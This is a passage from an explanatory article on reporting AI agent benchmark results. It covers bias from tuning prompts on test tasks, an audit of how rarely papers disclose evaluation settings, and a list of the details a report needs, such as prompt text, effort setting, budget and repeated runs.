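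$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,S_{i^*} + e'_{i^*}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,S_{i^*}\right]$$

In the example, the winning prompt scores an average of about 57% on the first 50 tasks and 50% on the next 50. METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks as a possible sign that the tester has fitted the agent to them too closely. With sets this small, though, luck alone would produce a 7-point difference.

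Holding out tasks makes the final score less precise. If a tester has 100 tasks and uses half of them to choose the prompt, the standard error of the final score is 7.1 points instead of the 5 that all 100 would give. The tester can recover some precision by swapping the halves, repeating the process and averaging the two final scores. If the halves lead to different prompts, the average describes the method of choosing prompts rather than any one prompt. Repeating every run makes the errors smaller, but some bias remains if the tester chooses and scores the prompt on the same tasks.

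### What developers and researchers disclose

Anthropic's recent reports include some of the details a reader needs. Anthropic broke down its results for Claude Fable 5 by effort level and based each FrontierCode score on five attempts. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an Anthropic score for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified that averages 25 trials at the highest thinking setting. Averaging 25 trials cuts the run-to-run error to a fifth of that for a single trial, but it doesn't show how many prompts the developer tried or whether a competitor's model received the same amount of tuning.

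Academic papers usually disclose much less. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields, and they had the full text of 4,766. They used a language model to extract the information and checked it by coding a sample themselves.

| Detail | Share of full texts that state it |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9% |
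| Whether built-in reasoning was on, for models that have it | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools, for models that can use them | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2% |

The figure for prompting includes any paper that describes its strategy at all, so the share that print the full prompt may be much lower. Reporting is improving slowly, with the share of papers that stated every applicable setting rising from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. The audit includes all kinds of tests, so the rates for agent benchmarks alone could differ.

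Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best model available at the time. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It grew by about 4 points a year.

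The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that undated tests took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median was 3.52 points. Those papers may be unusual in other ways, but 10.45 points could easily be too high for a typical paper.

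This gap depends on which model the researchers chose and does not measure how well they prompted it. Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how nine changes, such as removing tools or reasoning, could together reduce a SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9%. This drop is a poor guide to the effect of settings because only three of the nine steps use direct measurements on the benchmark, and all three also switch to an older model.

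VERSIO-AI, a proposed reporting checklist, has 13 items, including the exact model version, reasoning effort, tools, scaffold, prompting strategy and number of runs. Under the proposal, journals would reject outright any paper that omits one of three items, but the prompting strategy isn't among the three. Zhu and colleagues have a separate list, which adds token budgets, retry rules and software versions. Neither list includes how much tuning each model received, although unequal tuning alone can create a false lead of several points.

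### What a report should state

Evaluators have published most of this information before. The joint report on OpenAI's o1 by US AISI (2024), the American AI safety institute, and its British counterpart had separate sections on the design of the agent, the number of attempts and their cost, uncertainty, and sampling settings. To interpret an agent's score, a reader needs at least six things:

- Prompt text: the full wording, including the format instructions and any message the scaffold sends when the agent stops or makes an error. A label such as "ReAct" isn't enough, because two ReAct prompts can contain different instructions and examples.
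- Source of demonstrations: who or what wrote them, how the tester chose them, and how the tester checked that they contain no test tasks. If the agent retrieves examples as it works, the report should describe the whole library.
- Effort setting: the developer's name for the level and, if possible, the average number of reasoning tokens the model used. AISI's transcripts show that a model set to high may hardly reason at all.
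- Budget: the limits on tokens, steps, time and submitted answers, and how many runs ended because they reached one.
- Tuning effort: how many prompts the tester tried for each model, how much time that took, and which tasks the tester used to choose between them.
- Repeated runs: how many there were, whether the score is their average or the best of them, and how much they varied.

Most of this fits into a few sentences, as in this invented example: "Both models used the prompt in the appendix, which has no demonstrations. They ran at high effort, with up to 10 million tokens and one submitted answer per task. We chose the prompt from six candidates, running each candidate once with both models on 50 development tasks. On 200 other tasks, model A solved 61% and model B solved 58%, averaged over five runs. The token limit ended 3% of A's runs and 9% of B's." Readers can see that B might catch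 up with a larger budget and that neither model had its own prompt.
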